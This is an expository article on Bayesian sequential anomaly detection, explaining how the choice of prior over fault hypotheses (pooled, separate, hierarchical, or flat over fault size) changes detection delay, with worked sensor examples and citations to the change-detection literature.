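# How the prior over possible faults affects the speed of anomaly detection

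## Detecting a fault by comparing hypotheses

Anomaly detection is the task of noticing, from data as they arrive, that something has gone wrong, such as a sensor drifting, a disease starting to spread, or a computer chip returning wrong sums. A Bayesian monitor does this by comparing hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that nothing is wrong. Each fault hypothesis specifies which part of the data is faulty and how, for example that the third thermometer reads two degrees too high. Before any data come in, the monitor's designer gives every fault hypothesis a weight. These weights, which form the prior, affect how soon the monitor can raise an alarm, especially when the fault affects only one of many places.

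### Likelihood ratios, nats and the evidence rate

Suppose a healthy sensor gives normally distributed readings with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault shifts the mean to 1. The likelihood ratio of a reading x is its probability density if the sensor is faulty, f₁(x), divided by its density if the sensor is healthy, f₀(x). The ratio is about 4.5 for a reading of 2, which favours the fault, and about 0.6 for a reading of 0, which favours a healthy sensor.

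The ratios of independent readings multiply. Adding is easier, so statisticians use the ratios' natural logarithms, which are measured in nats. One nat is a factor of about 2.7, a factor of ten is 2.3 nats, and a factor of a thousand is 6.9 nats.

In the sensor example the log ratio of a reading works out at x − ½. Faulty readings average 1, so each adds half a nat on average to the case for the fault, while each healthy reading takes half a nat away. The first of these averages is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between faulty and healthy data:

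D(f₁‖f₀) = the average of log[f₁(x)/f₀(x)] when x comes from f₁

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For a shift of μ standard deviations it is μ²/2, so a fault half as large yields a quarter of the evidence per reading. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) plots a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, which is too small to see in the graph. Such a shift yields 0.005 nats per reading, and the detector in the paper's example took around 500 readings to detect it.

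The evidence rate is the average growth of the log evidence per observation. It equals the divergence when the monitor tests for exactly the fault that occurred.

### The Bayes factor

Usually nobody knows the fault in advance. The monitor then averages over its fault hypotheses, using the prior weights, and compares the average with the null hypothesis:

Bayes factor = (sum over fault hypotheses of weight × probability of the data under that hypothesis) / (probability of the data under the null hypothesis)

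Multiplying the Bayes factor by the prior odds that anything is wrong gives the odds after seeing the data.

Because the numerator is an average, it depends on how the designer spread the weights. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Bayesian Model Comparison* illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 65 times in 100. It compares a model in which the coin is very nearly fair with one in which the chance of heads could be anything. If the second model spreads its weight evenly over all chances from 0 to 1, the Bayes factor in favour of "fair" is about 0.13, so the evidence points to a biased coin. The chapter then tries another prior that statisticians use to express ignorance, which puts nearly all its weight on coins that almost always land heads or almost always land tails. The Bayes factor rises above 5, so the same flips now favour "fair", because this prior puts hardly any weight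 on coins with a chance of heads near 65%. Changing the prior shifts the log Bayes factor by about 3.8 nats.

The choice of prior hardly matters for estimating the coin's bias, because both priors lead to nearly the same range of plausible values. A prior that has little effect on measuring a fault can still impair the decision about whether there is one.

### A fault that starts at an unknown time

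The time when a fault starts, which statisticians call the change point, is also unknown. The detection delay is the number of observations between the change point and the alarm. Any monitor can have a short delay if it is allowed to raise many false alarms, so a delay is meaningful only alongside a measure of false alarms.

Two measures of false alarms are common. The average run length is the expected time to a false alarm when nothing is wrong. With hourly readings, an average run length of 1,000 means a false alarm about every six weeks. The probability of false alarm is the chance that the alarm comes before the fault, and it makes sense only if the change point has a prior distribution.

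*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studies how quickly a detector can identify that a language model has started to make things up. It measures time in tokens, the word fragments that the model outputs one at a time. Texts in the study are about 120 tokens long, so allowing a false alarm in 1% of texts requires a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 per token.

E. S. Page proposed the best-known detection rule in 1954. It is called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", and it keeps a running total of the log likelihood ratios that may never fall below zero:

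Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log[f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)]), starting from W₀ = 0

The alarm sounds when Wₙ exceeds a threshold b. Wₙ is floored at zero so that later evidence of a fault doesn't first have to cancel a large negative total built up over a long healthy period. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) recounts that Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM is optimal in the limit of rare false alarms, and that George Moustakides later proved it is exactly optimal. Of all rules with the same average run length, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay, where the worst case is taken over every possible change point and every possible run of data before it. Setting b to the logarithm of the desired average run length is enough to guarantee that run length.

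Albert Shiryaev, working in the 1960s, put a prior on the change point instead. In Shiryaev's model the fault begins at each step with a fixed small probability ρ, if it has not begun already. The monitor tracks pₙ, the probability that the fault is already present, in two moves. It first allows for the chance that the fault has just begun, and then applies Bayes' rule to the new reading, whose likelihood ratio is L:

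qₙ = pₙ₋₁ + (1 − pₙ₋₁)ρ

pₙ = qₙL / (qₙL + 1 − qₙ)

The alarm sounds when pₙ reaches a set level, such as 0.99. If the model is right, no other rule with the same probability of false alarm has a shorter average delay.

The two kinds of optimality favor different rules in practice. Halme and Koivunen simulated CUSUM and Shiryaev's rule on a shift of half a standard deviation, with both tuned to an average run length of 1,000. CUSUM was faster in the worst case, where the fault was present from the first reading, but Shiryaev's rule was faster for many faults that began later.

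### How long detection takes

Lorden's work also supplies the basic law of the subject. When false alarms have to be rare, no rule can beat a worst-case delay of roughly

delay ≈ log(average run length) / D(f₁‖f₀)

and CUSUM attains it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's contributions, counts this as the first optimality result for worst-case detection. The reasoning behind the law is bookkeeping. Each faulty observation supplies D nats on average, the limit on false alarms requires the monitor to collect log(average run length) nats before it stops, and the delay is the one divided into the other. For a shift of half a standard deviation D is 0.125, so an average run length of 1,000 means a delay of about 55 readings. Making false alarms ten times rarer costs another 18. The delays that Halme and Koivunen simulated grew along just this slope.

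All this assumes a single known fault. With a family of fault hypotheses there is one more term. The Bayes factor is a sum of non-negative terms, so it can never be smaller than the term for the true fault, which is that fault's weight times its likelihood ratio. A monitor that sounds the alarm when the Bayes factor crosses a threshold will therefore do so, at the latest, when the log likelihood ratio of the true fault reaches the log threshold plus minus the logarithm of the weight. That last quantity is the prior cost. A weight of 1 in 1,000, for instance, has a prior cost of 6.9 nats. Hence the approximation behind all the cases that follow:

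**delay ≈ (log threshold + prior cost) / evidence rate**

Halme and Koivunen arrive at the same term from the side of the threshold. They run one CUSUM for each fault hypothesis, and a hypothesis with weight p has to clear b − log p where a certain one would have to clear b. (Whether the monitor then averages the hypotheses or takes the best-fitting one is a choice that matters more for systems with many streams.)

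Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's rule for a shift of one standard deviation, with a 1% chance at each reading that the fault begins. With the threshold on the odds at 6.9 nats, the average delay was 18.6 readings. Dividing the threshold by the evidence rate, which ignores the prior over faults, gives 13.5. With the threshold at 11.5 nats, the figures were 27.6 and 22.6. The simple ratio therefore gives the right increase in delay between the two thresholds but is about five readings too low at both. Most of that shortfall comes from a different prior, the one on the start time. The rule begins with odds of about one to a hundred that the fault is present, and the readings must first make up for those low odds. The rest arises because the last reading usually carries the total some way past the threshold.

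The approximation is a rule of thumb for averages, and single runs vary widely around it. It assumes that readings are independent and that healthy behaviour is known.

### Two ways for a prior to slow detection

If a prior gives the true fault too little weight, detection takes longer, but the added delay grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of that weight. For a shift of one standard deviation and a threshold of 1,000, the delay is about 14 readings if the monitor is looking for this fault alone, about 28 if the fault has a weight of 1 in 1,000, and about 41 if it has a weight of one in a million. Faults with the same weight need the same amount of extra evidence, measured in nats, but a faint fault that produces evidence at a tenth of the rate needs ten times as many readings to supply it.

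The prior may instead contain no hypothesis that resembles the fault. Detection then depends on the nearest wrong hypothesis, and evidence accumulates more slowly. If the monitor is designed for a shift of h and the true shift is μ, each reading adds hμ − h²/2 nats on average. For a true shift of 1, a monitor designed for 1 gains 0.5 nats per reading, and one designed for 0.5 gains 0.375, which lengthens the delay from 14 readings to a still tolerable 18. A monitor designed for a shift of 2 gains nothing on average and can reach the threshold only through chance fluctuations. One designed for 3 loses 1.5 nats per reading because the data fit "healthy" better than they fit the only fault in its prior. More data then make detection less likely, whereas they would eventually overcome a low prior weight on the correct hypothesis.

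Itkin proves the general version, that a CUSUM-type detector's evidence rate cannot exceed the Kullback-Leibler divergence, whatever score it adds up. The detector reaches that limit only if its score is the true log likelihood ratio, up to a change of scale and offset. Itkin also measured the loss from using an imperfect score. The signals available for each token carried an estimated 3.5 nats about whether the model was making things up, which would allow detection in 1.3 tokens at an average run length of 100. A trained detector caught fewer than a third of the cases, and needed 11 to 13 tokens for those it caught. Its score achieved about 1/4.5 of the available divergence, so the poor match between score and fault explains more than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The 1.3-token limit is uncertain, though, because the estimate of 3.5 nats rests on a simplified model of the signals,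 and a CUSUM built on that same kind of model took 41 tokens.

### Pooled, separate and hierarchical priors

When there are many streams (sequences of readings from different sensors, places or machines), the designer has to decide how faults in different streams are related. A simple example is a house with ten clocks, some of which may be wrong.

A **pooled prior** assumes that all streams share one fault size. This suits the morning after the change to summer time, when every clock in the house is an hour slow. Evidence from ten clocks then adds up fast because it all concerns a single number. But if only the kitchen clock is slow because its battery is failing, the hypothesis that all the clocks are slow by the same amount doesn't match the fault.

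Under a **separate prior**, each stream has a fixed probability of being faulty, independent of the others. Each clock might have a 1% chance of being wrong, whatever the others show. The hypotheses now include the failing kitchen clock, with a low prior probability. But finding three wrong clocks gives no reason to doubt the fourth.

Under a **hierarchical prior**, some parameters of the prior, such as the share of faulty streams, are unknown, and the monitor estimates them from the data. For example, the probability that a clock is wrong rises after the monitor finds three other wrong clocks and falls after it finds nine correct ones.

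*Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem* (Scott and Berger, 2010) works out the weights that two priors give to each set of candidate variables that might affect an outcome. The same arithmetic applies to deciding which of m streams are faulty. If each stream is independently faulty with a fixed probability p, a particular set of k faulty streams has weight pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ. If p is unknown and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, each possible number of faulty streams gets the same total weight, 1/(m + 1), which is split equally among all sets of that size.

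The hierarchical prior therefore penalises each additional fault less than the one before. With 30 streams, it makes "no fault" 30 times as probable as "this one stream is faulty", a difference of 3.4 nats. Going from nine faulty streams to ten lowers the prior probability by a factor of only 2.1. With 60 streams, the factor for the first fault is 60, so the penalty also adjusts to the size of the system, unlike the penalty under a fixed p.

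That adjustment guards against false alarms but reduces sensitivity. Scott and Berger simulated ten real effects among 90 noise variables. When p was fixed at one half, ten of the noise variables were wrongly identified as real. When p was learned from the data, none were, but the probability assigned to one of the mid-sized real effects dropped from 99% to 22%.

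## One biased sensor among a hundred

A hundred sensors each send one reading per step. When healthy, their readings are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The monitor's designer knows when a fault would begin and how large a bias it would cause, so the prior only needs to cover which sensors might be faulty. The alarm sounds when the Bayes factor reaches 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

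This case is simpler than real monitoring, but it isolates the effect of the prior and allows a fair comparison. When there is no fault, the expected value of the Bayes factor is exactly 1 at every step, whatever the prior. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is therefore at most one in a thousand. So all the priors below meet the same limit on false alarms and differ only in how long they take to detect the fault.

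These delays are approximate. The log evidence fluctuates from step to step, but the calculation replaces it with its expected growth and ignores how far it overshoots the threshold at the last reading. *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (Tartakovsky and Spivak, 2023) makes the same simplifications to motivate its results before proving them. Where the approximation gives a delay of 23 steps, the delay in single runs has a standard deviation of nearly ten steps.

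### A single faulty sensor

In the first case, one sensor has a bias of 1 and the other 99 are healthy. The faulty sensor supplies half a nat of evidence per step. If the designer knows in advance which sensor is at risk, the delay is 6.9 / 0.5, or about 14 steps.

Suppose instead that exactly one sensor can fail and the designer has no idea which. Each sensor then gets a weight of 1/100. Chang and Berger (2016), in *Comparison of Bayesian and Frequentist Multiplicity Correction For Testing Mutually Exclusive Hypotheses*, analyse this prior for a signal that can appear in only one of n channels. The prior cost is log 100, or 4.6 nats, so the delay is

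(6.9 + 4.6) / 0.5 = 23 steps.

Not knowing which sensor is biased delays detection by nine steps, and this extra delay stays modest even with enormous numbers of sensors. *Bayesian Adjustment for Multiplicity* (Berger and Scott, 2009) mentions the search for a signal in a trillion energy channels at CERN. With a bias of 1 in a single channel, the total delay would be 69 steps.

A designer who can't rule out simultaneous faults needs a prior over subsets of sensors. If each sensor independently has a fault probability of 0.01, the true hypothesis has prior weight 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 1 in 270. The first factor contributes 4.6 nats, as before, and the second contributes another nat because the other 99 sensors must all be healthy. The total of 5.6 nats gives a delay of 25 steps.

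Under the hierarchical prior, with every fault probability from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start, each possible number of faulty sensors has a weight of 1/101. The hundred ways of having one faulty sensor share that weight, so the true hypothesis gets

1 / (101 × 100) = 1 / 10,100.

Its prior cost is 9.2 nats, half for the number of faulty sensors and half for the location. The delay is 32 steps.

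(The separate and hierarchical priors both keep some weight for the case in which no sensor is faulty. Dropping that case and rescaling the rest would shorten the 25 steps to 24 and leave the 32 unchanged.)

Making all subsets of sensors equally likely amounts to a separate prior with a fault probability of 0.5. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ subsets then has a log prior probability of about −69 nats, and the delay is about 152 steps. This prior treats all subsets alike but is far from neutral about the number of faults. Scott and Berger point out that it concentrates tightly around half of the candidates. With 100 sensors, the number of faulty ones has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so one fault is almost as extreme as none.

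Restricting the prior to small subsets helps, but less than using the hierarchical prior, even though the hierarchical prior covers every subset. Tartakovsky and Spivak let the designer limit the number of affected streams. With a limit of three, 166,750 subsets remain, and if they are weighted equally, the delay for a lone fault is 38 steps, longer than under the hierarchical prior. Nearly all of these subsets contain exactly three sensors, so those subsets receive nearly all the weight. The hierarchical prior avoids this by first dividing the weight among the possible numbers of faults, then among the subsets of each size.

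### How pooling dilutes the evidence

Under a pooled prior, all 100 sensors share one bias. If the monitor tests for a shared bias of h, the faulty sensor contributes h − h²/2 nats per step on average and each healthy sensor takes away h²/2. The total is

h − 100 × h²/2 nats per step.

The evidence rate is largest at h = 0.01, where it equals 0.005 nats per step. A monitor that tests for the right fault gets 0.5 nats per step from the faulty sensor, so pooling cuts the rate by a factor of 100, the number of sensors. The delay becomes 6.9 / 0.005, or about 1,380 steps.

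A monitor that tests for a shared bias uses only the average of the 100 readings. That average has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a bias of 1 in one sensor moves it by 0.01, a tenth of a standard deviation. A shift this small is hard to detect, even if the fault is obvious in that sensor's own readings.

If k of N sensors have the same bias μ, the same calculation gives a best shared bias of kμ/N and an evidence rate k/N times that of the correct hypothesis, so pooling multiplies the delay by N/k. The delay only doubles when half the sensors are faulty, but with one faulty sensor in a thousand it is about 13,800 steps, against 28 under the prior that allows exactly one fault. Detection is much faster under that prior because not knowing which sensor is faulty adds only ln N to the evidence the monitor must collect.

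The figure of 1,380 steps is a best case, because it assumes that the designer picked the best shared bias. The evidence grows only if the assumed bias is below 0.02. A monitor that tests for a shared bias of 0.1 loses an average of 0.4 nats of evidence per step when one sensor has a bias of 1.

### A small bias in every sensor

Suppose instead that the fault is widespread and all 100 sensors have a bias of 0.1. Each sensor supplies 0.005 nats per step, so together they supply half a nat, the same as the lone fault. (Halme and Koivunen also held the total at half a nat when they compared practical tests on 100 streams.) Under every prior, the faulty sensors now have a bias of 0.1.

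Under the pooled prior, the delay for this fault is 14 steps, because the single hypothesis is correct and has a weight of 1. Under the hierarchical prior, the hypothesis that all 100 sensors are faulty has a weight of 1/101, since there is only one such subset. This weight lowers the log of the hypothesis's term in the Bayes factor by 4.6 nats, and the term alone reaches the threshold by step 23. The alarm comes sooner, at about 16 steps, because subsets that leave out a few sensors fit almost as well and add to the total.

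The prior that allows exactly one fault contains no hypothesis that fits. The Bayes factor is then the average of 100 likelihood ratios, one for each sensor. Jensen's inequality, which holds that the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, gives a limit on how fast it can grow. After n steps, the log likelihood ratio of a sensor with a bias of 0.1 is normal with mean 0.005n and variance 0.01n, so the ratio itself averages e^(0.01n). Hence

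expected log evidence ≤ log e^(0.01n) = 0.01n,

which can't reach 6.9 nats before about step 690. That is the optimistic end of the range. A single sensor's term on its own would need some 2,300 steps.

Under the separate prior with a fault probability of 0.01, the Bayes factor is a product with one factor of 0.99 + 0.01 × (likelihood ratio) for each sensor. The same inequality gives

expected log evidence ≤ 100 × log(0.99 + 0.01e^(0.01n)),

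and the right-hand side reaches 6.9 at about step 210. This limit is close to the truth: working out the expectation numerically gives a crossing at about step 227. The correct hypothesis is in the prior this time, but it treats the 100 faults as 100 separate coincidences at 4.6 nats each, 460 nats in all. On its own that hypothesis would take 935 steps to trigger the alarm. The alarm comes earlier because of the many subsets with fewer faults, which fit less well but have far more weight.

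A fault probability of 0.5 works well here, although it did so badly on the lone fault. The monitor in effect assumes an average bias of 0.05 per sensor, which is half the true shift, and it still collects three quarters of the evidence that a monitor designed for the full shift would. The delay is about 18 steps.

| Prior | One sensor biased by 1 | All 100 sensors biased by 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
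| Faulty sensors known in advance | 14 | 14 |
| Exactly one fault, each sensor equally likely | 23 | not before 690 |
| Separate, fault probability 0.01 | 25 | not before 210 |
| Hierarchical, fault probability uniform on 0 to 1 | 32 | at most 23 |
| Separate, fault probability 0.5 | 152 | 18 |
| Pooled, with the best shared bias | 1,380 | 14 |

Delays are in steps. The pooled row makes the pooled prior look better than it is, because it uses a shared bias of 0.01 in one column and 0.1 in the other. The other rows also assume the right bias for each fault. A designer who doesn't know the size of the bias must spread the prior's weight over possible sizes too.

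### Why the hierarchical prior loses so little

The hierarchical prior isn't the fastest in either column, but it is never far behind the best prior that treats all sensors alike. Scott and Berger's formula for its weights implies a general limit on how far behind it can fall, though they don't state this limit.

Any rival prior that treats the sensors alike gives all subsets of k sensors the same weight. There are C(100, k) such subsets and their weights add up to at most 1, so each can have a weight of at most 1/C(100, k). The hierarchical prior gives each subset exactly 1/101 of that maximum. This is true for every k, so whatever the data, the hierarchical Bayes factor is at least 1/101 of the rival's. Its logarithm is therefore lower by at most log 101, or 4.6 nats, which is a delay of about nine steps at half a nat per step.

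The gap is nine steps for both the lone fault (23 versus 32 steps) and the widespread fault (14 steps versus an upper limit of 23), which is this maximum. The guarantee applies only if both priors assume the same fault size and the designer has no real knowledge of the fault's location. A designer who knows that sensor 37 has a worn cable can give that sensor extra weight, and may then beat the hierarchical prior by more than nine steps.

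The monitor's estimate of the fault probability also shows the adaptation. Once the data show that one sensor is faulty and 99 are healthy, the estimate is 2/102, or about 2%. If all 100 prove faulty, it is 101/102. The monitor ends up with a sparse prior in the first case and a nearly pooled one in the second, for a penalty of 4.6 nats.

The penalty for each additional fault shrinks and eventually reverses. Going from k faulty sensors to k + 1 multiplies the weight of a particular subset by (k + 1)/(100 − k). Once k reaches 50, this factor exceeds 1, and each further fault makes the subset more probable. Scott and Berger describe this reversal as a multiplicity penalty turning into a "multiplicity advantage". In the example, the penalties for the first 50 faults add up to 67 nats, and the advantages of the next 50 cancel them exactly.

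### Correcting for many comparisons

A designer who checks a hundred sensors has a hundred chances to mistake noise for a fault. Statisticians call this multiple comparisons, or multiplicity. Berger and Scott give the example of 10,000 genes that have no effect, of which tests with a 5% error rate would still flag about 500. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 100 sensors, this amounts to requiring 4.6 nats more evidence, the same as the penalty from the prior "exactly one, each equally likely".

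In a Bayesian analysis, the correction for the number of sensors has to come from the prior, because the Bayes factor between two fixed hypotheses, such as "sensor 37 is faulty" and "nothing is wrong", stays the same however many other sensors the designer adds. Scott and Berger trace the idea to Harold Jeffreys, who called it "correcting for selection" in 1939, and stress that it differs from the penalty that Bayes factors already place on complicated models.

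A fixed fault probability doesn't adjust to the number of sensors. If the designer keeps it at 0.01 but extends the system from 100 to 10,000 sensors, the prior implies about 100 faults. The negative log prior probability of a lone fault is then 105 nats, most of which comes from the other 9,999 sensors being healthy. The detection delay rises from 25 steps to 224, compared with a rise from 32 to 51 under the hierarchical prior. With the hierarchical prior, the estimated fault probability falls towards zero as healthy sensors accumulate, so the monitor performs roughly as it would have if the designer had chosen a suitably low probability from the start.

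In Scott and Berger's simulation with 90 noise variables, learning the prior probability of a real effect eliminated the false positives but left one mid-sized real effect with a posterior probability of only 22%. Most of that loss comes from the correction itself. When they set the prior to the true share of real effects, leaving nothing to learn, the same effect still reached only 35%. The further drop from 35% to 22% comes from having to learn the share, as does the difference between 25 and 32 steps in the sensor example.

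Setting the probability to one half is a poor way to express ignorance in both the simulation and the sensor example, but it causes opposite errors. It made the analysis in the simulation report effects too readily, while it makes the sensor monitor far too slow. The errors differ because the null hypothesis is weighted differently. Scott and Berger's analysis with equal weights treats "no effects" as one of 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, with no more weight than any other, so a single noise variable needs no extra evidence to be included. The monitor instead weighs the null hypothesis against the entire family of faults, so the 69 nats count against the lone fault.

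Some analysts avoid averaging over the fault probability by plugging in the value that fits the data best. Scott and Berger show that this shortcut, called empirical Bayes, can produce unjustified certainty. If "no faults" fits better than any other subset, even slightly, the best-fitting probability is exactly zero, and the method treats it as certain that nothing is wrong. They simulated 10,000 data sets with 14 candidate variables each. Depending on the sample size, the estimate was exactly 0 in 723 to 820 of them and exactly 1 in 747 to 781. The simulation was designed so that about 667 data sets would contain no effects and about 667 would contain all 14, so the estimate reached the extremes only somewhat more often than it should have. The unjustified certainty is the more serious defect, particularly early in monitoring, when a new fault has produced little evidence and "no faults"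 often fits best.

### Should the prior favour few faults?

A uniform distribution on the fault probability gives equal weight to every number of variables. Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi (2026), in *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection*, attribute this rule to Jeffreys and report serious problems with it. They conclude that the choice of prior depends on how much sparsity the analyst requires.

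Womack and Taylor-Rodríguez (2026), in *Bayesian Multiplicity Correction in the Probabilistic Forward Stepwise Framework*, object that the rule counts the subsets of each size but doesn't discourage large ones. In their simulations, with hundreds of candidate variables of which only a few mattered, the rule failed to concentrate on the true set. Only priors whose weights fall off about as fast as a Poisson distribution succeeded. They quote an earlier version of Berger and colleagues' paper as calling such priors "too parsimonious to be called objective", and reply that an objective prior should enforce parsimony.

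Their evidence concerns finding the exact set of real effects, which is harder than detecting that at least one exists. Under the hierarchical prior, the 99 subsets that pair the faulty sensor with one healthy sensor together have twice the weight of the subset containing only the faulty sensor. A monitor that has to identify the right set must first rule out these pairs. They don't hinder an alarm, because each pair also implies that there is a fault.

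In the sensor example, sparser priors detect the lone fault slightly sooner but the widespread one much later. One prior that Womack and Taylor-Rodríguez compare concentrates the fault probability closer to zero as the number of candidates grows. With its density proportional to (1 − p)⁹⁹, the monitor detects the lone fault in 26 steps instead of 32, but the widespread fault can't trigger the alarm before about step 90. A Poisson distribution with a mean of one fault gives 25 steps for the lone fault and at least 207 for the widespread one. This is almost the same as fixing the fault probability at 0.01, so the monitor largely loses the ability to learn that probability. Saving six or seven steps seems too small a gain to justify this loss unless the designer has good reason to exclude widespread faults.

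### Shared noise and unknown start times

The example assumes that the sensors' noise is independent. Chang and Berger study common background noise, where every pair of channels has the same correlation. This correlation changes the evidence rates but not the prior weights, since any one of the hundred sensors could still be faulty. With a correlation of one half, a lone bias of 1 yields 0.99 nats per step instead of 0.5, because comparing the faulty sensor with the others cancels much of the noise. Under the prior that allows exactly one fault, the delay falls from 23 steps to 12. Chang and Berger prove that with more than two channels, the probability of the true channel goes to 1 as the correlation approaches 1.

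The widespread fault becomes much harder to detect because a small bias in all sensors resembles the noise they share. Its evidence rate drops from 0.5 to about 0.01 nats per step. Even with the pooled prior, which is exactly right for this fault, the delay rises from 14 steps to about 700. Changing the prior over subsets can't help much here because the data contain so little evidence.

The assumption of a known start time is easier to drop. Tartakovsky and Spivak sum the mixture likelihood ratios over all possible start times. When nothing is wrong, the expected value of this sum after n steps is n, rather than 1. They prove that the probability of a false alarm is at most the prior mean of the start time divided by the threshold. To keep the same bound as with a known start time, the threshold must rise by a factor equal to that mean, which adds the logarithm of the mean to the evidence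 required.

If the fault starts after 1,000 steps on average, a one-in-a-thousand limit on false alarms requires a threshold of one million instead of 1,000. At half a nat per step, the additional 6.9 nats take 14 more steps, so detecting the single fault would take about 46 steps under the hierarchical prior and 37 under a prior that allows exactly one fault. Under a pooled prior, the same 6.9 nats would add 1,380 steps.

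Tartakovsky and Spivak also prove that their method achieves the shortest possible delay, to a first approximation, for any prior that gives every subset some weight. The theorem applies in the limit of extremely rare false alarms, where the log threshold grows without bound and any fixed amount of extra evidence the prior requires becomes negligible. But a separate prior with a fault probability of 0.5 would come within 10% of the shortest delay for the lone fault only once the permitted chance of a false alarm was around 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

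## A single data stream with a fault of unknown size

In the example with a hundred sensors, the designer knew how large the bias would be. Usually the designer doesn't, so even with a single stream the prior has to cover many possible sizes and both directions. Suppose the readings are normal with standard deviation 1, and a fault would shift their mean from 0 to an unknown value μ at a known time. The designer gives μ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation t, which makes upward and downward shifts equally likely. A small t suits faint faults, while a large t allows almost any size.

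### Averaging over the size of the shift

For a known shift μ, the likelihood ratio after n readings with sample mean m is exp(nmμ − nμ²/2). The Bayes factor is the average of this ratio over the prior, so the next step is to multiply by the prior density of μ and integrate. The exponent becomes

nmμ − ½(n + 1/t²)μ².

This is quadratic in μ, so completing the square leaves a standard Gaussian integral, and the result is

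**Bayes factor = (1 + nt²)^(−1/2) × exp[n²m²t² / (2(1 + nt²))]**

Once nt² is large, the exponential is close to exp(nm²/2), the likelihood ratio of the best-fitting shift, and the factor in front is close to 1/(t√n). This factor is roughly the share of the prior that agrees with the data, because n readings determine the shift to within about 1/√n, while the prior spreads over a range of about t. Its negative logarithm serves as the prior penalty. Unlike the penalty for not knowing which sensor is faulty, it keeps growing with n, but only as half the logarithm of n.

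Putting the true shift in place of m gives approximate delays for a threshold of 1,000:

| Prior on the shift | True shift 1 | True shift 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Size known in advance | 14 | 1,380 |
| t = 0.1 | 46 | 1,770 |
| t = 1 | 18 | 2,150 |
| t = 100 | 27 | 3,110 |
| Equal mixture of t = 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 | 21 | 2,030 |

For a shift of 1, the prior with t = 1 adds four readings to the delay, and no other normal prior centred on zero does better. Setting t = 100 overestimates the typical fault a hundredfold and adds 13 readings. Underestimating is worse, because with t = 0.1 a shift of 1 lies ten standard deviations from zero, and the delay more than triples. The alarm still sounds eventually, because a normal distribution gives every size some weight and the estimated shift moves towards the data. By reading 46 the estimate has reached about 0.32.

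Widening the prior tenfold delays detection by 4.6 readings, because detection needs 2.3 more nats of evidence and each reading supplies half a nat. t would have to be about a million before the wide prior became as slow as the one with t = 0.1. For a shift of only 0.1, detection with t = 100 takes about 1,700 more readings than it would if the size were known.

The mixture in the last row is a small hierarchical prior, since it leaves t itself unknown. It can trail the best of its four components by at most log 4, or 1.4 nats. (With many streams, every faulty one brings its own unknown size and its own cost.)

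Billio, Casarin and colleagues (2025) face the same choice in *Bayesian Outlier Detection for Matrix-variate Models*, where they test whether a new observation in economic data is an outlier. Their alternative hypothesis is the ordinary forecast, flattened by an amount that the analyst chooses. They show that this amount can determine whether an observation counts as an outlier. One of their remedies averages the Bayes factor over many amounts, much as the mixture does over t. The answer then depends on the weights in the average, so they also propose choosing the amount from the distribution of the Bayes factor itself.

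### Why a flat prior never raises the alarm

For any given set of readings, the Bayes factor goes to zero as the prior width t grows, because the prior weight near the observed shift goes to zero. With t fixed, a real shift eventually triggers the alarm, because evidence that grows in proportion to n eventually exceeds a penalty that grows with log n. But widening the prior delays the alarm, and the delay can grow without limit. A prior that is perfectly flat over all sizes has infinite total weight (statisticians call it improper), and when it is treated as the limit of ever wider priors, the monitor never detects anything.

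This is one form of Lindley's paradox, also called the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. In *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, Robert (2013) separates two effects that go by the name. The one Dennis Lindley described in 1957 concerns the amount of data. Suppose the mean of 16,818 readings lies 1.96 standard errors from zero, just far enough for a conventional test at the 5% level to report a real shift. With t = 1 and even prior odds, the probability that nothing is wrong is 95%. Robert doesn't think this matters much in practice, because if the shift were real, the sample mean would move more standard errors from zero as readings accumulated, and both methods would then find the shift.

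The other effect occurs when the data stay fixed and the prior widens. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a textbook, calls it Bartlett's paradox, and this is the effect that stops a monitor from raising alarms. Robert denies that it is a paradox, because someone who is completely undecided about what the alternative would look like has no grounds for choosing it over a definite value.

Vagueness about the healthy state is much less dangerous. In *Bagel*, which presents a fast algorithm for detecting changes, Yang, Fearnhead and Grose (2026) note that the prior on the level before the change can often be improper, while the prior on the change must be proper. The healthy level appears under both hypotheses, so the arbitrary constant in an improper prior cancels from the Bayes factor. The size of the fault appears only under the fault hypotheses, so its constant does not cancel.

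### Flat priors in simulations

Ross (2014), in *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters*, tested a range of priors on simulated waiting times drawn from an exponential distribution, in which a rate of 3 means an average wait of a third of a time unit. In one experiment the rate jumps from 1 to 3 at reading 50, and in another from 5 to 10. After every reading, Fearnhead and Liu's (2007) filter computes the probability that no change has happened yet, and the alarm sounds when this drops below a level c. The prior on the time between changes has a mean and a standard deviation of 200 readings. The rates before and after a change are independent draws from one Gamma distribution, a standard prior for positive quantities. Ross made the Gamma distribution flatter or more concentrated and ran each setting 10,000 times.

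With the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for expressing ignorance and here an improper one, the filter detected no changes at all. Proper priors worked, but more slowly the flatter they were. For the jump from 1 to 3 with c = 0.2, the delay was about 19 readings under a Gamma(1, 1) prior, 22 under Gamma(0.1, 0.1) and 31 under Gamma(0.01, 0.01). A frequentist method, a generalised likelihood ratio test with an average run length of 200, needed about 10. (The published table gives delays 50 readings longer. It appears to count from the start of the sequence, because elsewhere in the paper the same test finds this change in 13 to 21 readings even with a stricter limit on false alarms.)

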